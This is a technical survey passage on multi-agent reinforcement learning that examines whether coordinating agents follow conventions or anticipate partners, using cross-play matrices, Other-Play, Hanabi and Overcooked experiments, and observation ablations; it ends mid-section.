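# Testing whether learning agents share conventions or anticipate each other's strategies

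## Conventions, anticipation and coincidence as explanations of coordination

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed, and training adjusts the policy to increase a numerical *reward*. In cooperative tasks the agents share one reward, so a team that coordinates well scores well, but the score does not show how the agents coordinate. They may follow an arbitrary rule that training happened to fix, they may predict what their partner is about to do, or each may simply behave in a way that suits the other. The difference matters in practice when an agent meets a partner it did not train with.

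Two robots approach each other in a narrow corridor, and a camera records each one moving to its own right and passing without slowing down. The recording would look the same under three different explanations. The coordination could be coincidental, meaning that neither robot responds to the other or relies on an agreement with it. For example, both might follow fixed timetables that happen to fit, with the first robot moving to its right-hand wall four seconds after setting off because its next delivery is on that side, and the second moving to its own right for an unrelated reason. The robots could instead be following a convention, if both have learned to keep right in corridors. Or they could be using anticipation, where each watches the other's heading, predicts which side it will take and steers for the free one.

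The same puzzle arises in real systems, such as the simulated vehicles in *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Everett and colleagues, 2017), whose training rewarded them for reaching a goal quickly without collisions. The vehicles had no rule of the road, no communication and no knowledge of each other's goals, yet two of them swapping places passed on the right. They still did so when the experimenters shifted the starting positions slightly, but at a larger offset they changed sides to take a shorter, smoother path. Two vehicles of different sizes and speeds passed on the left. The preferred side depended largely on how the network was initialised and on the random training cases, as one would expect of a convention, but the switch at a larger offset shows that the policy also took account of the other vehicle's position.

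Research on people has also produced both explanations. In *Crowd behaviour during high-stress evacuations in an immersive virtual environment*, pairs of participants avoided each other on the right in more than 95% of trials in a virtual corridor, compared with 81% in an earlier experiment in a real corridor, and the researchers inferred that participants were following an existing social convention. In *Spontaneous behavioral coordination between avoiding pedestrians requires mutual anticipation*, Murakami, Tomaru and colleagues (2022) intervened on pairs of pedestrians and concluded that their coordination depends on each anticipating the other. The two findings are compatible, because people with a strong side preference may also watch each other as they pass.

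### The formal setting

Most of the experiments use a model called the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Several agents act at once in a world that has some true state. Each sees only part of that state and chooses an action from what it has seen so far. The actions together determine the reward, which all agents share, and the probabilities of the next state. In the corridor, the state includes both robots' positions and destinations, while each robot may see only the other's position. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, define the model by nine components, which together form a tuple:

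$$\langle N,\ S,\ \mu,\ \{A_i\},\ \{O_i\},\ T,\ Z,\ R,\ \gamma \rangle$$

Here $N$ is the set of agents, $S$ the set of states and $\mu$ the distribution of the first state. Agent $i$ has a set of actions $A_i$ and a set of possible observations $O_i$. The function $T$ gives the probability of each next state given the current state and everyone's actions, $Z$ gives the probability of what the agents then observe, and $R$ is the shared reward. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agents must find a joint policy that maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right]$.

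A lone agent with a partial view can often compensate with memory. An agent with teammates must also predict what they will do. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025), an earlier paper by the same group, puts this as "If you can't see, you must predict." A convention can make this prediction unnecessary, since a robot doesn't need to look at a partner that always keeps right.

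Researchers usually train and test such teams in *self-play*, where agents play with their training partners or copies of themselves. *Cross-play* pairs agents from separate training runs, with no chance to adapt to each other beforehand. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) use cross-play to measure *zero-shot coordination*, which is coordination with an independently produced partner at the first meeting. They note that agents with high self-play scores often do very badly in cross-play.

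### What makes a regularity a convention

The philosopher David Lewis gave the most influential analysis of convention in *Convention* (1969). He began with coordination problems, situations in which people benefit from coordinating their actions and can do so in more than one way. An example is two people dodging each other as they approach. In the payoff table of *Modeling the Formation of Social Conventions from Embodied Real-Time Interactions* (2018), two agents that both turn right receive 10 each, while agents that choose different manoeuvres collide and get nothing. Both turning left would also solve the problem.

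Lewis's definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out, concerns a regularity R in the behaviour of a population that meets the same kind of situation again and again. R is a convention if these five conditions hold:

1. All members of the population follow R.
2. Each member expects the others to follow it.
3. Their preferences about the possible combinations of actions are roughly the same.
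4. Each member prefers that all follow R, as long as no more than one person fails to.
5. Some other regularity R′, which nobody could follow at the same time as R, would serve too: each member would prefer that all follow R′ if no more than one person failed to.

The conditions must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows they hold, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on without end. Condition 4 makes a convention self-perpetuating (a robot that goes left among robots that keep right will crash), and condition 5 makes it arbitrary.

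Researchers can check condition 5 directly with trained agents. Chen and colleagues started from the same initial network and trained one policy to follow left-handed rules and another to follow right-handed ones, adding a small penalty for passing on the unwanted side. Both policies resolved the encounters. The outcome can vary even without such a penalty. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018) reported that two incompatible conventions, driving on the left and driving on the right, emerged over 20 training runs of a traffic game for ten agents.

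Common knowledge is harder to transfer to a neural network, and some philosophers doubt that even human conventions need it. In 1975, Tyler Burge raised a related objection. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe, as a matter of religion, that theirs is the only possible language. Burge argued that they still speak it by convention, because it arose by historical accident and they could have learned a different one with similar effort. His account suits artificial agents better, because it requires only that another training run could have produced an alternative such as "keep left", not that the network represents that alternative. Here, *convention* means a regularity that solves a coordination problem, persists because each party expects it, and could have been otherwise. In a trained agent, this expectation may amount to no more than the fact that training preserved the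 rule because partners were following it too.

Arbitrariness also comes in degrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cailin O'Connor holds that "almost everything is at least a little conventional". Chen and colleagues' vehicles illustrate this. When they meet head-on, neither side is better. As the offset grows, one side becomes the shorter way round, and the choice depends less on convention and more on geometry.

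### Anticipation and level-k reasoning

Level-k reasoning is economists' standard model of how far people carry their predictions of one another. As *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* (2025) describes it, a level-0 player makes a non-strategic move, often a random or eye-catching one, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to level 1, and so on. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) surveyed experiments on people's first responses to unfamiliar games and found most players between levels 1 and 3.

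One of their examples can be adapted to the corridor. Suppose the corridor narrows to a doorway that admits one robot at a time. If one robot goes and the other waits, the one that goes receives *a*, which is greater than 1, and the one that waits receives 1. If both go or both wait, neither receives anything. Against a level-0 partner that chooses at random, going earns *a*/2 on average and waiting earns 1/2, so a level-1 robot goes. A level-2 robot expects its partner to go, so it waits. Level 3 goes, and level 4 waits. A level-1 robot and a level-2 robot can therefore get through the doorway, but two level-1 robots both go and block it, and two level-2 robots both wait.

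If a fraction *v* of the population goes, a random pair coordinates with probability 2*v*(1 − *v*), which is at most one half. This can still exceed the rate in the game's symmetric equilibrium, where everyone randomises and pairs coordinate with probability 2*a*/(1 + *a*)², or 37.5% when *a* is 3. Crawford and colleagues call such success an "accidental (though statistically predictable) by-product" of the players' rules of thumb. Every player above level 0 predicts what an imagined partner will do, so a level-2 robot waits even when its actual partner is another level-2 robot. This report uses *anticipation* in a stricter sense, to mean that an agent chooses its action by predicting what its particular partner will do, and changes the action when the prediction changes. Level-k reasoning describes how deep a prediction goes, not whether the agent bases it on evidence about its partner.

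In the original corridor, level-k reasoning can make robots look as if they follow a convention of keeping right. Suppose that level-0 robots drift right 60% of the time and that a clean pass has a payoff of 10. A level-1 robot then expects 6 from going right and 4 from going left, so it goes right, and so does every level above it.

### Why recordings of familiar partners are not enough

A policy prescribes an action for every history an agent might observe, but a recording contains only the histories that occurred. For example, a robot that always keeps right and one that watches its partner and takes the free side behave identically as long as the partner keeps right, so longer recordings with that partner will not distinguish them. They would differ if the partner went left, which the usual partner never does. Partners that occasionally stray provide some useful cases, but an obstacle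 or a shared clock may have moved both robots at once, and then the match between their movements is no evidence that one responded to the other.

Statistics of dependence run into the same difficulty. The most common one is *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y) = \sum_{x}\sum_{y} \Pr(x,y)\,\log\frac{\Pr(x,y)}{\Pr(x)\,\Pr(y)}$$

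$H(X)$ is the entropy of $X$, a measure of how uncertain it is, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $Y$ is known. Base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats. Suppose each robot goes left half the time and right half the time, and the two always choose the same manoeuvre. Left–left and right–right then each have probability 1/2, whereas each would have probability 1/4 if the robots chose independently. Each contributes ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = ½ bit, so the mutual information is one bit, and seeing one robot's choice is enough to know the other's.

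One robot might produce that bit by choosing at random while the other watches and follows. Two robots that each follow a fixed timetable, alternating between left and right, would also produce it without responding to anything. Two robots that keep right at every meeting score zero, because there was no uncertainty to remove. Tessera and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own measure of coupling between simultaneous actions, which conditions on what both agents currently observe and cannot distinguish fixed roles from agents that adapt to each other.

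An intervention avoids this problem by producing the missing histories. If an experimenter tosses a coin to decide which side the partner takes, no clock or obstacle can explain the agent's response. The table gives predictions for pure forms of each mechanism in the corridor. In the last column, the experimenter swaps left and right in everything one robot sees and does, and leaves its partner unchanged.

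| Mechanism | A separately trained partner takes over | The experimenter forces the partner to the other side | The agent loses its observations | The experimenter relabels the options for one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coincidental coordination (fixed timetable) | Passes only if the new partner's movements happen to fit | Same action as before; collision | Same action as before; still passes | Collision |
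| Convention (always keep right) | Passes partners that keep right, collides with those that keep left | Same action as before; collision | Same action as before; still passes | Collision |
| Anticipation | Passes once it can predict the new partner | Changes its action, if it sees the move in time | Falls back on a guess or a default | Still passes |

The timetable and the keep-right rule give the same result in every column but the first. Swapping agents among many partners helps to tell the two apart, because agents that follow conventions should fall into groups whose members coordinate well with one another. Resuming each robot's training in an empty corridor can also separate them. The timetable robot still has a delivery to make on the right-hand side, but with no other robots to avoid, the keep-right robot has no reason to follow its rule and can save time by driving straight.

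An agent that anticipates its partner may have learned to predict only the partner it trained with, so a swap hurts it as badly as it hurts an agent that follows conventions. Relabelling can also hurt an agent whose prediction starts from a guess tied to the labels, like the level-k robots that expect a drift to the right. A fall in the score after a swap is therefore, on its own, weak evidence of a convention. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, go further than most in accepting that such a fall reveals a convention, but they object that it does not show which convention the agents used, or where in the game they used it. They add that sorting recorded moves into categories cannot show what would happen without a convention, so they block the moves and measure how much worse the agents do.

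### Where the categories overlap

Agents that anticipate each other can end up sharing a convention. Boutilier (1996), in *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates*, gives an example in which two agents earn a reward if both go left or both go right. Each agent counts its partner's past moves, starting from one for each side, uses the counts to predict the next move, and chooses the best reply. In the first round the counts are level, so both choose at random. If both happen to go left, each now counts two lefts and one right, so both go left again, and each further round strengthens the prediction. If one goes left and the other right, each expects its partner to repeat its move, so both switch and fail to match again. The counts are then level, and both choose at random once more. Since each random try succeeds half the time, only one pair in eight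 is still uncoordinated after five rounds. Boutilier's aim is for agents to reach a convention, the point at which "learning and deliberation can cease".

Before that point the agents are still predicting, but a test could easily miss it. After ten rounds of going left together, each agent's counts are eleven to one in favor of left. If the experimenter forces the partner right once, the agent will still go left, as it would if it followed a fixed rule. It would take ten forced moves to level the counts and an eleventh to reverse the prediction, so the agents would appear to follow a convention in a short experiment, and only a longer one would show that they anticipate each other.

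A convention can also tell an agent how to respond to its partner. Hu and colleagues give an example from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partners' cards but not their own and rely on hints. A hint that a card is green guarantees only its colour, but if two players have agreed to name a colour only when the card is safe to play, "green" also means "playable". Other conventions can build on this one. For example, a player who does not play a card after such a hint may be signalling something more urgent. An agent that follows these rules responds to its partner at every turn, so it will react to a forced hint and play worse when it cannot see the hints. On both tests it resembles an agent that anticipates. However, the link between hint and meaning is arbitrary, and a partner from another training run may have learned a different one.

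### Two meanings of "grounded"

The literature often contrasts conventions with "grounded" behaviour, but uses "grounded" in at least three senses. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, a grounded policy is one whose actions depend on what the agent observes. Hu and colleagues, whose off-belief learning method trains agents without any assumed shared convention, call a policy grounded if it infers from a partner's past actions only what the rules guarantee they reveal. The Hanabi player who treats "green" as "playable" is grounded in the first sense, because its play depends on the hint, but not in the second, because it infers more from the hint than the rules guarantee. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses the word for coordination around whatever both agents are attending to in the current episode. This report uses *observation-based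 policy* for a policy whose actions depend on observations, and *literal play* for inferring from a partner's action only what the rules guarantee.

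## Swapping partners between separately trained teams

Agents that learned together may depend on their particular partners to succeed, and the simplest test is to split them up. Researchers train the same kind of team several times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the network's starting weights and the chance events of training. They then compare the original teams' scores (self-play) with those of mixed pairs (cross-play).

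### The cross-play matrix

Suppose a two-player game has $S$ training runs, and run $i$ produces one policy for each position, $\pi_i^1$ and $\pi_i^2$. The *cross-play matrix* has a row and a column for every run. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the average return $J$ when the first player comes from run $i$ and the second from run $j$:

$$X_{ij} = J(\pi_i^1, \pi_j^2)$$

The diagonal contains the self-play scores, and every other entry is a cross-play score. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, set out the usual way of averaging the two kinds separately:

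$$\overline{SP} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i} X_{ii} \qquad\qquad \overline{XP} = \frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} X_{ij}$$

The gap is $\overline{SP} - \overline{XP}$. To see how it works, take four training runs of the corridor robots, with 10 points for a clean pass and none for a collision. The robots from runs 1 and 2 keep right, and those from runs 3 and 4 keep left:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 10 & 0 & 0 \\ 10 & 10 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 10 & 10 \\ 0 & 0 & 10 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

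The average self-play score is 10. Of the twelve other entries, four are 10 and eight are 0, so the average cross-play score is 40/12, or about 3.3, and the gap is about 6.7. No pair of robots scores 3.3, and the average hides the two blocks visible in the matrix. The gap also depends on how many conventions training might settle on. With ten equally likely conventions instead of two, about nine in ten pairings would fail, although no robot would depend on its convention any more than before.

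### The lever game

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, reduced the problem to a game with ten levers. Two players each pull one lever without seeing the other's choice. If they pull the same lever, they score 1 point for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they score nothing.

The nine better levers are equally good in self-play, so each training run settles on whichever one its random start favoured, and the team earns the full point. Two agents from separate runs then match with probability 1/9, so cross-play averages 0.11, which is 0.89 below the self-play score. Level-k reasoning does not help. Against a level-0 partner that pulls at random, a level-1 player expects 0.1 from any 1-point lever and 0.09 from the remaining lever, so it too chooses arbitrarily among the nine. Hu and colleagues had tried level-k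 training in the card game Hanabi before they devised their own method, and it did not produce high cross-play scores.

Their method, Other-Play, uses the symmetries of a game. A symmetry is a relabelling $\phi$ of states, observations and actions that leaves the rules and rewards exactly as they were. In the lever game, any shuffle of the nine 1-point levers is a symmetry, but no symmetry can move the 0.9 lever, because its payoff would change. Self-play looks for the joint policy that maximizes $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$. Other-Play instead maximizes the average return when the partner's policy has gone through a random relabelling:

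$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

$\Phi$ is the set of all the game's symmetries, and each is equally likely. Suppose both players pull the 0.9 lever with probability $p$ and otherwise pull one of the nine. When both go for the odd lever they always match. When both go for one of the nine, the relabelling scatters the partner's choice, and they match one time in nine. The expected return is

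$$0.9\,p^2 + \tfrac{1}{9}(1-p)^2$$

This is 0.11 when $p$ is 0, 0.9 when $p$ is 1, and lower than 0.9 everywhere in between. The agent therefore accepts 0.1 less reward to choose the only lever that a stranger can also single out. It would choose that lever even for a reward of 0.12, since anything above 1/9 beats guessing. In the experiment, run with 30 seeds, Other-Play agents earned 0.9 both in training and with separately trained partners. Self-play agents earned 1.0 in training but failed with strangers.

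An Other-Play agent pulls its lever without observing its partner or predicting anything about that particular partner, yet its gap is zero. It is less clear whether the agent follows a convention. Any other lever would work as well if everyone pulled it, as Lewis's fifth condition requires. But separate runs of Other-Play would not settle on a different lever, so the choice is not arbitrary in the way that driving on the right is. The agents share a training method that leads each of them to the same answer.

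This works only if the game contains something unique to find. With ten identical levers, Other-Play can do no better than 0.1. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) shows that even an optimal algorithm for the problem as Hu and colleagues had posed it must break ties arbitrarily. Developers could agree on a tie-breaking rule in advance, but that rule would itself be a convention, which zero-shot coordination is supposed to do without.

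### Early evidence of incompatible conventions

The best-known collapse in scores came from Hanabi, in which a perfect game scores 25. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) took the ten best agents from independent runs of one learning method, ACHA, and added an agent trained with another, Rainbow. They had every pair play 1,000 games. The agents scored 20 or more with copies of themselves but far less with each other, and some scored essentially zero with every other agent.

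The swapped teams seem to have collapsed because their agents had learned different meanings for hints. One ACHA agent hinted at a colour to indicate that its partner could probably discard its fourth card, while another used the different colours to indicate which card to play. The scoring also made the collapse look more complete. A team that loses all three lives gets zero, no matter how many cards it has already played, so a few misread hints can reduce a good score to nothing.

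Hu and colleagues later repeated the exercise with a stronger method, the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD). They trained twelve agents, using three seeds for each of four network designs. The agents scored an average of 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. In one failing pair, an agent named a certain colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but the partner took the hint to mean that it should play its second card.

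They then applied Other-Play by shuffling the five colours differently for each agent in every training game. Cross-play rose to 15.32, while self-play stayed almost level at 23.93. When the agents were also trained to predict whether a card was playable or discardable, cross-play reached 22.07. The shuffling prevents agents from giving different colours different meanings, so the improvement is good evidence that such meanings had caused much of the poor cross-play. It is not conclusive, because shuffling also exposes each agent to more varied play. Shuffling also doesn't remove every secret code. One agent trained with Other-Play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a rule that survives the shuffling because it treats all colours alike.

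In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich added a way to repair the mismatch, which strengthens the diagnosis. Agents in their traffic game gain 1 point for each goal they reach and lose 5 for each collision with another agent. Some training runs settled on driving on the left and others on the right. When the researchers put an agent from one run among nine from another, it did badly if the others drove on the opposite side.

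They then retrained the newcomer with a small set $D$ of observed moves from the group it was about to join. The training objective combines the usual expected reward with a bonus for making those moves likely:

$$J(\pi) + \lambda \sum_{(s,a)\in D} \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is an observed situation, $a$ is the action that a member of the group took in it, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the bonus. With twenty observed moves, two from each agent, training settled on the right side of the road, and the newcomer then did almost as well as an agent that had trained with the group. Imitating the same twenty moves without the reward did not produce a competent driver. The moves were too few to teach an agent to drive or to familiarise it with many new situations, but they were enough to determine which convention it learned. This is what one would expect if the agent already had the skill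 and lacked only the convention.

In a second game from the same paper, a speaker sees which of three landmarks is the goal and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener, which has to go to that landmark. If each landmark gets a different symbol, there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible languages, and speakers and listeners from separate training runs did poorly together. Imitation alone taught a speaker its partner's language, since the speaker only has to match three landmarks to three symbols. It failed for the listener, which also has to learn how to move.

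### Gaps without conventions

Agents can perform poorly with an unfamiliar partner even when there is no convention to disagree about. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three sources of the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners. Some training runs may have produced poor policies. Others may have produced good but brittle policies, which break down in situations that did not come up in training. The policies are fundamentally incompatible only in the third case.

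The Button Game is a small example of brittleness. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button can light one of two bulbs, one odd-numbered and one even-numbered, and the animal determines which one lights. Bob sees the lit bulb and guesses the animal, scoring 10 points if he is right and minus 10 if he is wrong. Alice and Bob don't need to agree on a convention, because whichever button she presses, the bulb's number is odd for one animal and even for the other.

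Ten pairs trained in self-play failed when the researchers swapped partners. Each Alice had settled on particular buttons, so her Bob had learned only the bulbs those buttons lit and guessed badly when a different Alice lit others. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with all ten Alices. The cross-play matrix of the ten self-play pairs looks just like one produced by incompatible conventions.

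Gessler and colleagues suspected that the same thing was happening in Overcooked, a popular test of coordination in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver soup. An agent might, for instance, freeze because its new partner had left a plate on an unusual counter. To test this, they ran games between agents from different training runs and saved every tenth state. Each agent then continued training with its usual partner but started each game from one of the saved states. They repeated this ten times during training and kept the total amount of training the same. Agents from different runs never trained together, so they could not develop a convention by playing with each other.

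| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap | Self-play, varied starts | Cross-play, varied starts | Gap, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

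In Forced Coordination, the varied starts removed nearly all of the gap. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, they more than doubled the cross-play score and eliminated the complete failures. Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor coverage of states, rather than incompatible policies, explains most of the poor cross-play in Overcooked. The table supports this conclusion for Forced Coordination, but gaps of 71 and 44 remain in the other two kitchens, and these could reflect either conventions or states that the procedure still missed. All the agents also drew on the same pool of starting states, which may have nudged the runs towards similar habits.

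The researchers then designed new kitchens in which coverage should not be enough. Only one cook can see the recipe, and the other has to infer it from its partner's behaviour. In one of these kitchens, agents with varied starts scored 156 with their own partners and −17 with strangers (wrong dishes lose points). Recordings showed self-play agents placing an ingredient on the middle counter as a signal, which a partner from another run did not understand. A gap that remains despite better coverage, in a game where one player has to inform the other, is much stronger evidence of a convention than the gap alone.

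### Small gaps without anticipation

The opposite mistake is to treat a small gap as evidence that agents anticipate each other. In Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, the gaps were close to zero even after ordinary self-play, which Gessler and colleagues attribute to there being few high-scoring strategies. Agents that have all found the same strategy can work together without predicting one another. The well-trained Bob in the Button Game also has no gap, because his rule works with any Alice and requires no model of her.

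Training can also lead every run to the same convention. The Rainbow agents in Hanabi learned nearly identical strategies. They mostly hinted at a card's rank, typically to show that the partner's most recent card was playable. Bard and colleagues speculated that this was partly because Rainbow remembered only the last action, which left it fewer strategies to find. An agent with so little memory can learn very little about its partner during a game.

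In the hunting game in Lerer and Peysakhovich's paper, two agents can collect plants for 1 point each, or step on a stag at the same moment for 5 points each. Stepping on the stag alone earns nothing, so plants are the safer choice early in training, when partners are unreliable. Agents trained with ordinary self-play did not learn to hunt together in any run. A cross-play matrix of those runs would show no failures to coordinate on a hunt, because no agent hunts, and would not reveal that a better convention existed. The researchers had to change the payoffs to produce a partner that hunted. After they recorded some of its moves, training with the imitation bonus often led new agents to hunt as well.

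A small gap between self-play and cross-play scores can be misleading, as more recent Hanabi agents show. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs*, found that a strong bonus for randomness during training, removed afterwards, greatly improves cross-play between seeds. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, tested such agents and found that they averaged 24.48 in self-play and 24.43 with partners from other seeds, a gap of 0.05. The agents scored only 11.64 with bots trained on records of human games, and 4.41 with a bot that follows the written conventions of a community of human players, though that bot scores 21.05 with itself. These outside scores show that the agents' success with one another did not come from a general ability to work out what a partner means. They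 do not establish whether the agents misread signals or merely met situations they had not seen.

Chirra and colleagues' main experiment produced small gaps of a different kind. They had large language models write policies as computer programs, test them only in self-play and revise them for up to two hours. On one of the OvercookedV2 kitchens where the cooks have to work out a signalling system during the game, programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174 in self-play and 172 in cross-play. The earlier methods in the comparison scored at most 6 in cross-play.

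The small gap alone could again mean that every program contained the same signals. But the researchers read the programs and found code that models the partner's behaviour, detects when a partner departs from an established convention and sets up a new one. This code is direct evidence of adaptation. The models may still have benefited from what they learned before the experiment, as Chirra and colleagues acknowledge. Memorised solutions are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens and its programs still beat every earlier method in cross-play.

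### Whether a new seed makes a new partner

Partners from different seeds come from the same code, so they may resemble each other more than strangers would. Hu and colleagues' test with people suggests this matters. Their self-play bot scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in seed. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 9.15 with the same bot and lost all their lives in 85% of games. They averaged 15.75 with an Other-Play bot and lost all their lives in 45% of games.

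Wolski and colleagues tested whether cross-play between seeds of one implementation predicts cross-play between separate developers' implementations of the same method. They trained agents with Other-Play in Yokai, a cooperative card game, and varied the type of network and code details such as the initial weights, the learning-rate schedule and the number of hidden layers. This produced 22 implementations with eight seeds each, or 176 policies. They discarded 11 implementations whose average self-play score was below 5, so that incompetent agents would not distort the comparison. Among the 11 they kept, cross-play scores averaged 4.89 between seeds of the same implementation (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17) and 4.85 between different implementations (4.75 to 4.94).

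Pairing agents from different implementations therefore hurt performance no more than pairing agents from different seeds. This is reassuring for researchers who can build only one implementation, although the study covers one game and one method, and a single team chose all the variations. The result does not show that the agents had no conventions. In one version of Yokai, according to published figures that Chirra and colleagues reproduce, Other-Play agents score 6.6 in self-play and 4.8 across seeds. If Wolski and colleagues' agents were similar, they also scored substantially lower with unfamiliar partners than in self-play, and the drop was about the same size whether the partner came from the same implementation or a different one.

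Eight seeds make 28 possible pairs, and each seed appears in seven of them, so one weak agent lowers seven scores. A formula that assumes independent measurements will therefore give a confidence interval that is too narrow. Wolski and colleagues avoided this by using each seed in only one pairing within its implementation, which leaves four pairs with no agent in common.

One implementation had three noticeably weak seeds out of eight. Wolski and colleagues warn that these would appear in a disproportionate number of pairings under the usual scheme, which uses all 28 possible pairs. This is not quite right. At least one weak seed appears in 18 of the 28 pairs, and the expected share is the same if the seeds are randomly split into four separate pairs, as in their scheme. Their scheme therefore leaves the expected average unchanged, but it has the advantage of giving an interval that reflects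 how few independent agents there were.

### Finding conventions in the matrix

The blocks in the corridor matrix suggest that cross-play can be used to find conventions as well as to compute a single average. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) define a convention as a set of policies that earn high returns together, and they look for such sets in the cross-play matrix. An adaptive policy may belong to several sets, although their algorithms assign each training policy to only one.

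Their first algorithm, spectral clustering, treats each row as a profile of how well one policy does with every partner, and groups policies whose profiles are alike. It measures the similarity of rows $i$ and $j$, after scaling the scores, as

$$A_{ij} = \exp\left(-\lVert X_i - X_j \rVert^2\right)$$

In the corridor example, with scores scaled to run from 0 to 1, the two robots that keep right have identical rows, so their similarity is 1. A robot that keeps right and one that keeps left differ by 1 in all four columns, so their similarity is $e^{-4}$, or about 0.02. The algorithm therefore puts the robots into two groups.

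The second algorithm looks for a compact approximation of the matrix, $X \approx ZWZ^{\top}$. Each row of $Z$ gives how strongly a policy belongs to each convention, and the diagonal matrix $W$ gives the reward for each convention. For the corridor, two conventions with a reward of 10 each reproduce the matrix exactly. This approximation assumes that any two policies with the same convention work well together, which is false in games where one player must lead and the other must follow.

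Both algorithms need the number of conventions in advance, and the researchers chose it using their knowledge of each game. In a test with four equally good conventions, some harder to discover than others, ordinary training produced many agents with the easy conventions and few with the harder ones. The researchers then trained a new agent with partners drawn equally from each group. When test partners were spread evenly over the four conventions, this agent earned up to 40% more than one trained on the original mixture. The benefit was largest when the researchers specified the correct number of groups.

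The full method also trains an agent for partners who may be able to change. Some of its training partners stick to one convention, while others have learned to adapt to only some of the conventions. In one game, two players try to choose the same one of eight actions over 20 rounds, and each action gives a different reward. With partners that never changed, the resulting agent scored 36.6 on a normalised scale, slightly below the 37.4 scored by a standard method, Fictitious Co-Play. With adaptive partners, it scored 52.6 against 24.0 for Fictitious Co-Play. Across the three games in which conventions gave different rewards, Sriraman and colleagues report gains of 10–50% with adaptive partners and losses of up to 5% with fixed ones.

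The agent's moves explain both results. When its partner keeps choosing the action with the lowest reward, most of the other methods' agents match it within one to three rounds. The ConventionPlay agent takes three to six, first choosing other actions to see whether the partner will follow, and matches the partner if it does not. Its choices depend on how this particular partner responds, which is closer to anticipation than to following a fixed convention. But the agent may not be making an explicit prediction, since a learned routine of trying better actions for a few rounds and then copying the partner could produce the same moves.

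Sriraman and colleagues say the main limitation of their method for finding conventions is that it relies on returns, and they suggest adding information about what the agents do. In the Button Game, for example, which needs no convention, sorting the ten self-play pairs by their scores would still separate pairs that had settled on different buttons.

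## Removing what agents can see or remember

Besides swapping an agent's partners, researchers can keep the partners the same and remove the information the agent would need to predict them. For example, a robot passing another in a corridor can anticipate its partner only if it has some information about where the partner is heading. If it passes just as reliably with its sensors disconnected, it cannot be predicting its partner from what it sees.

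Success without sensors rules out anticipation but could still result from convention or coincidence, since neither requires sensing. Failure is harder to interpret, because the robot may have needed its sensors only to find the walls.

### Blind, open-loop and memoryless agents

A *blind agent* trains and plays with no observations. If it uses a *feed-forward* network, which computes its output from the current input alone, its action probabilities are the same at every step. A *recurrent* network carries an internal state from one step to the next, and that state can change even when the input doesn't, so a blind recurrent agent can in effect count steps and work through a fixed sequence of actions. An *open-loop policy* receives the time step directly and can do the same. An agent without memory still receives observations but must act on the current one alone. It can swerve when its partner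 swerves, but it cannot learn the partner's habits by watching.

| Agent | What it can do | What the task does not require, if the agent succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Blind, feed-forward | Repeat one action, or one random mix of actions | Responding to a partner, or keeping time |
| Blind, recurrent | Follow a fixed sequence of actions | Responding to a partner |
| Open-loop | Follow a fixed sequence of actions | Responding to a partner |
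| Sighted, without memory | React to what it observes now | Remembering what a partner did earlier |

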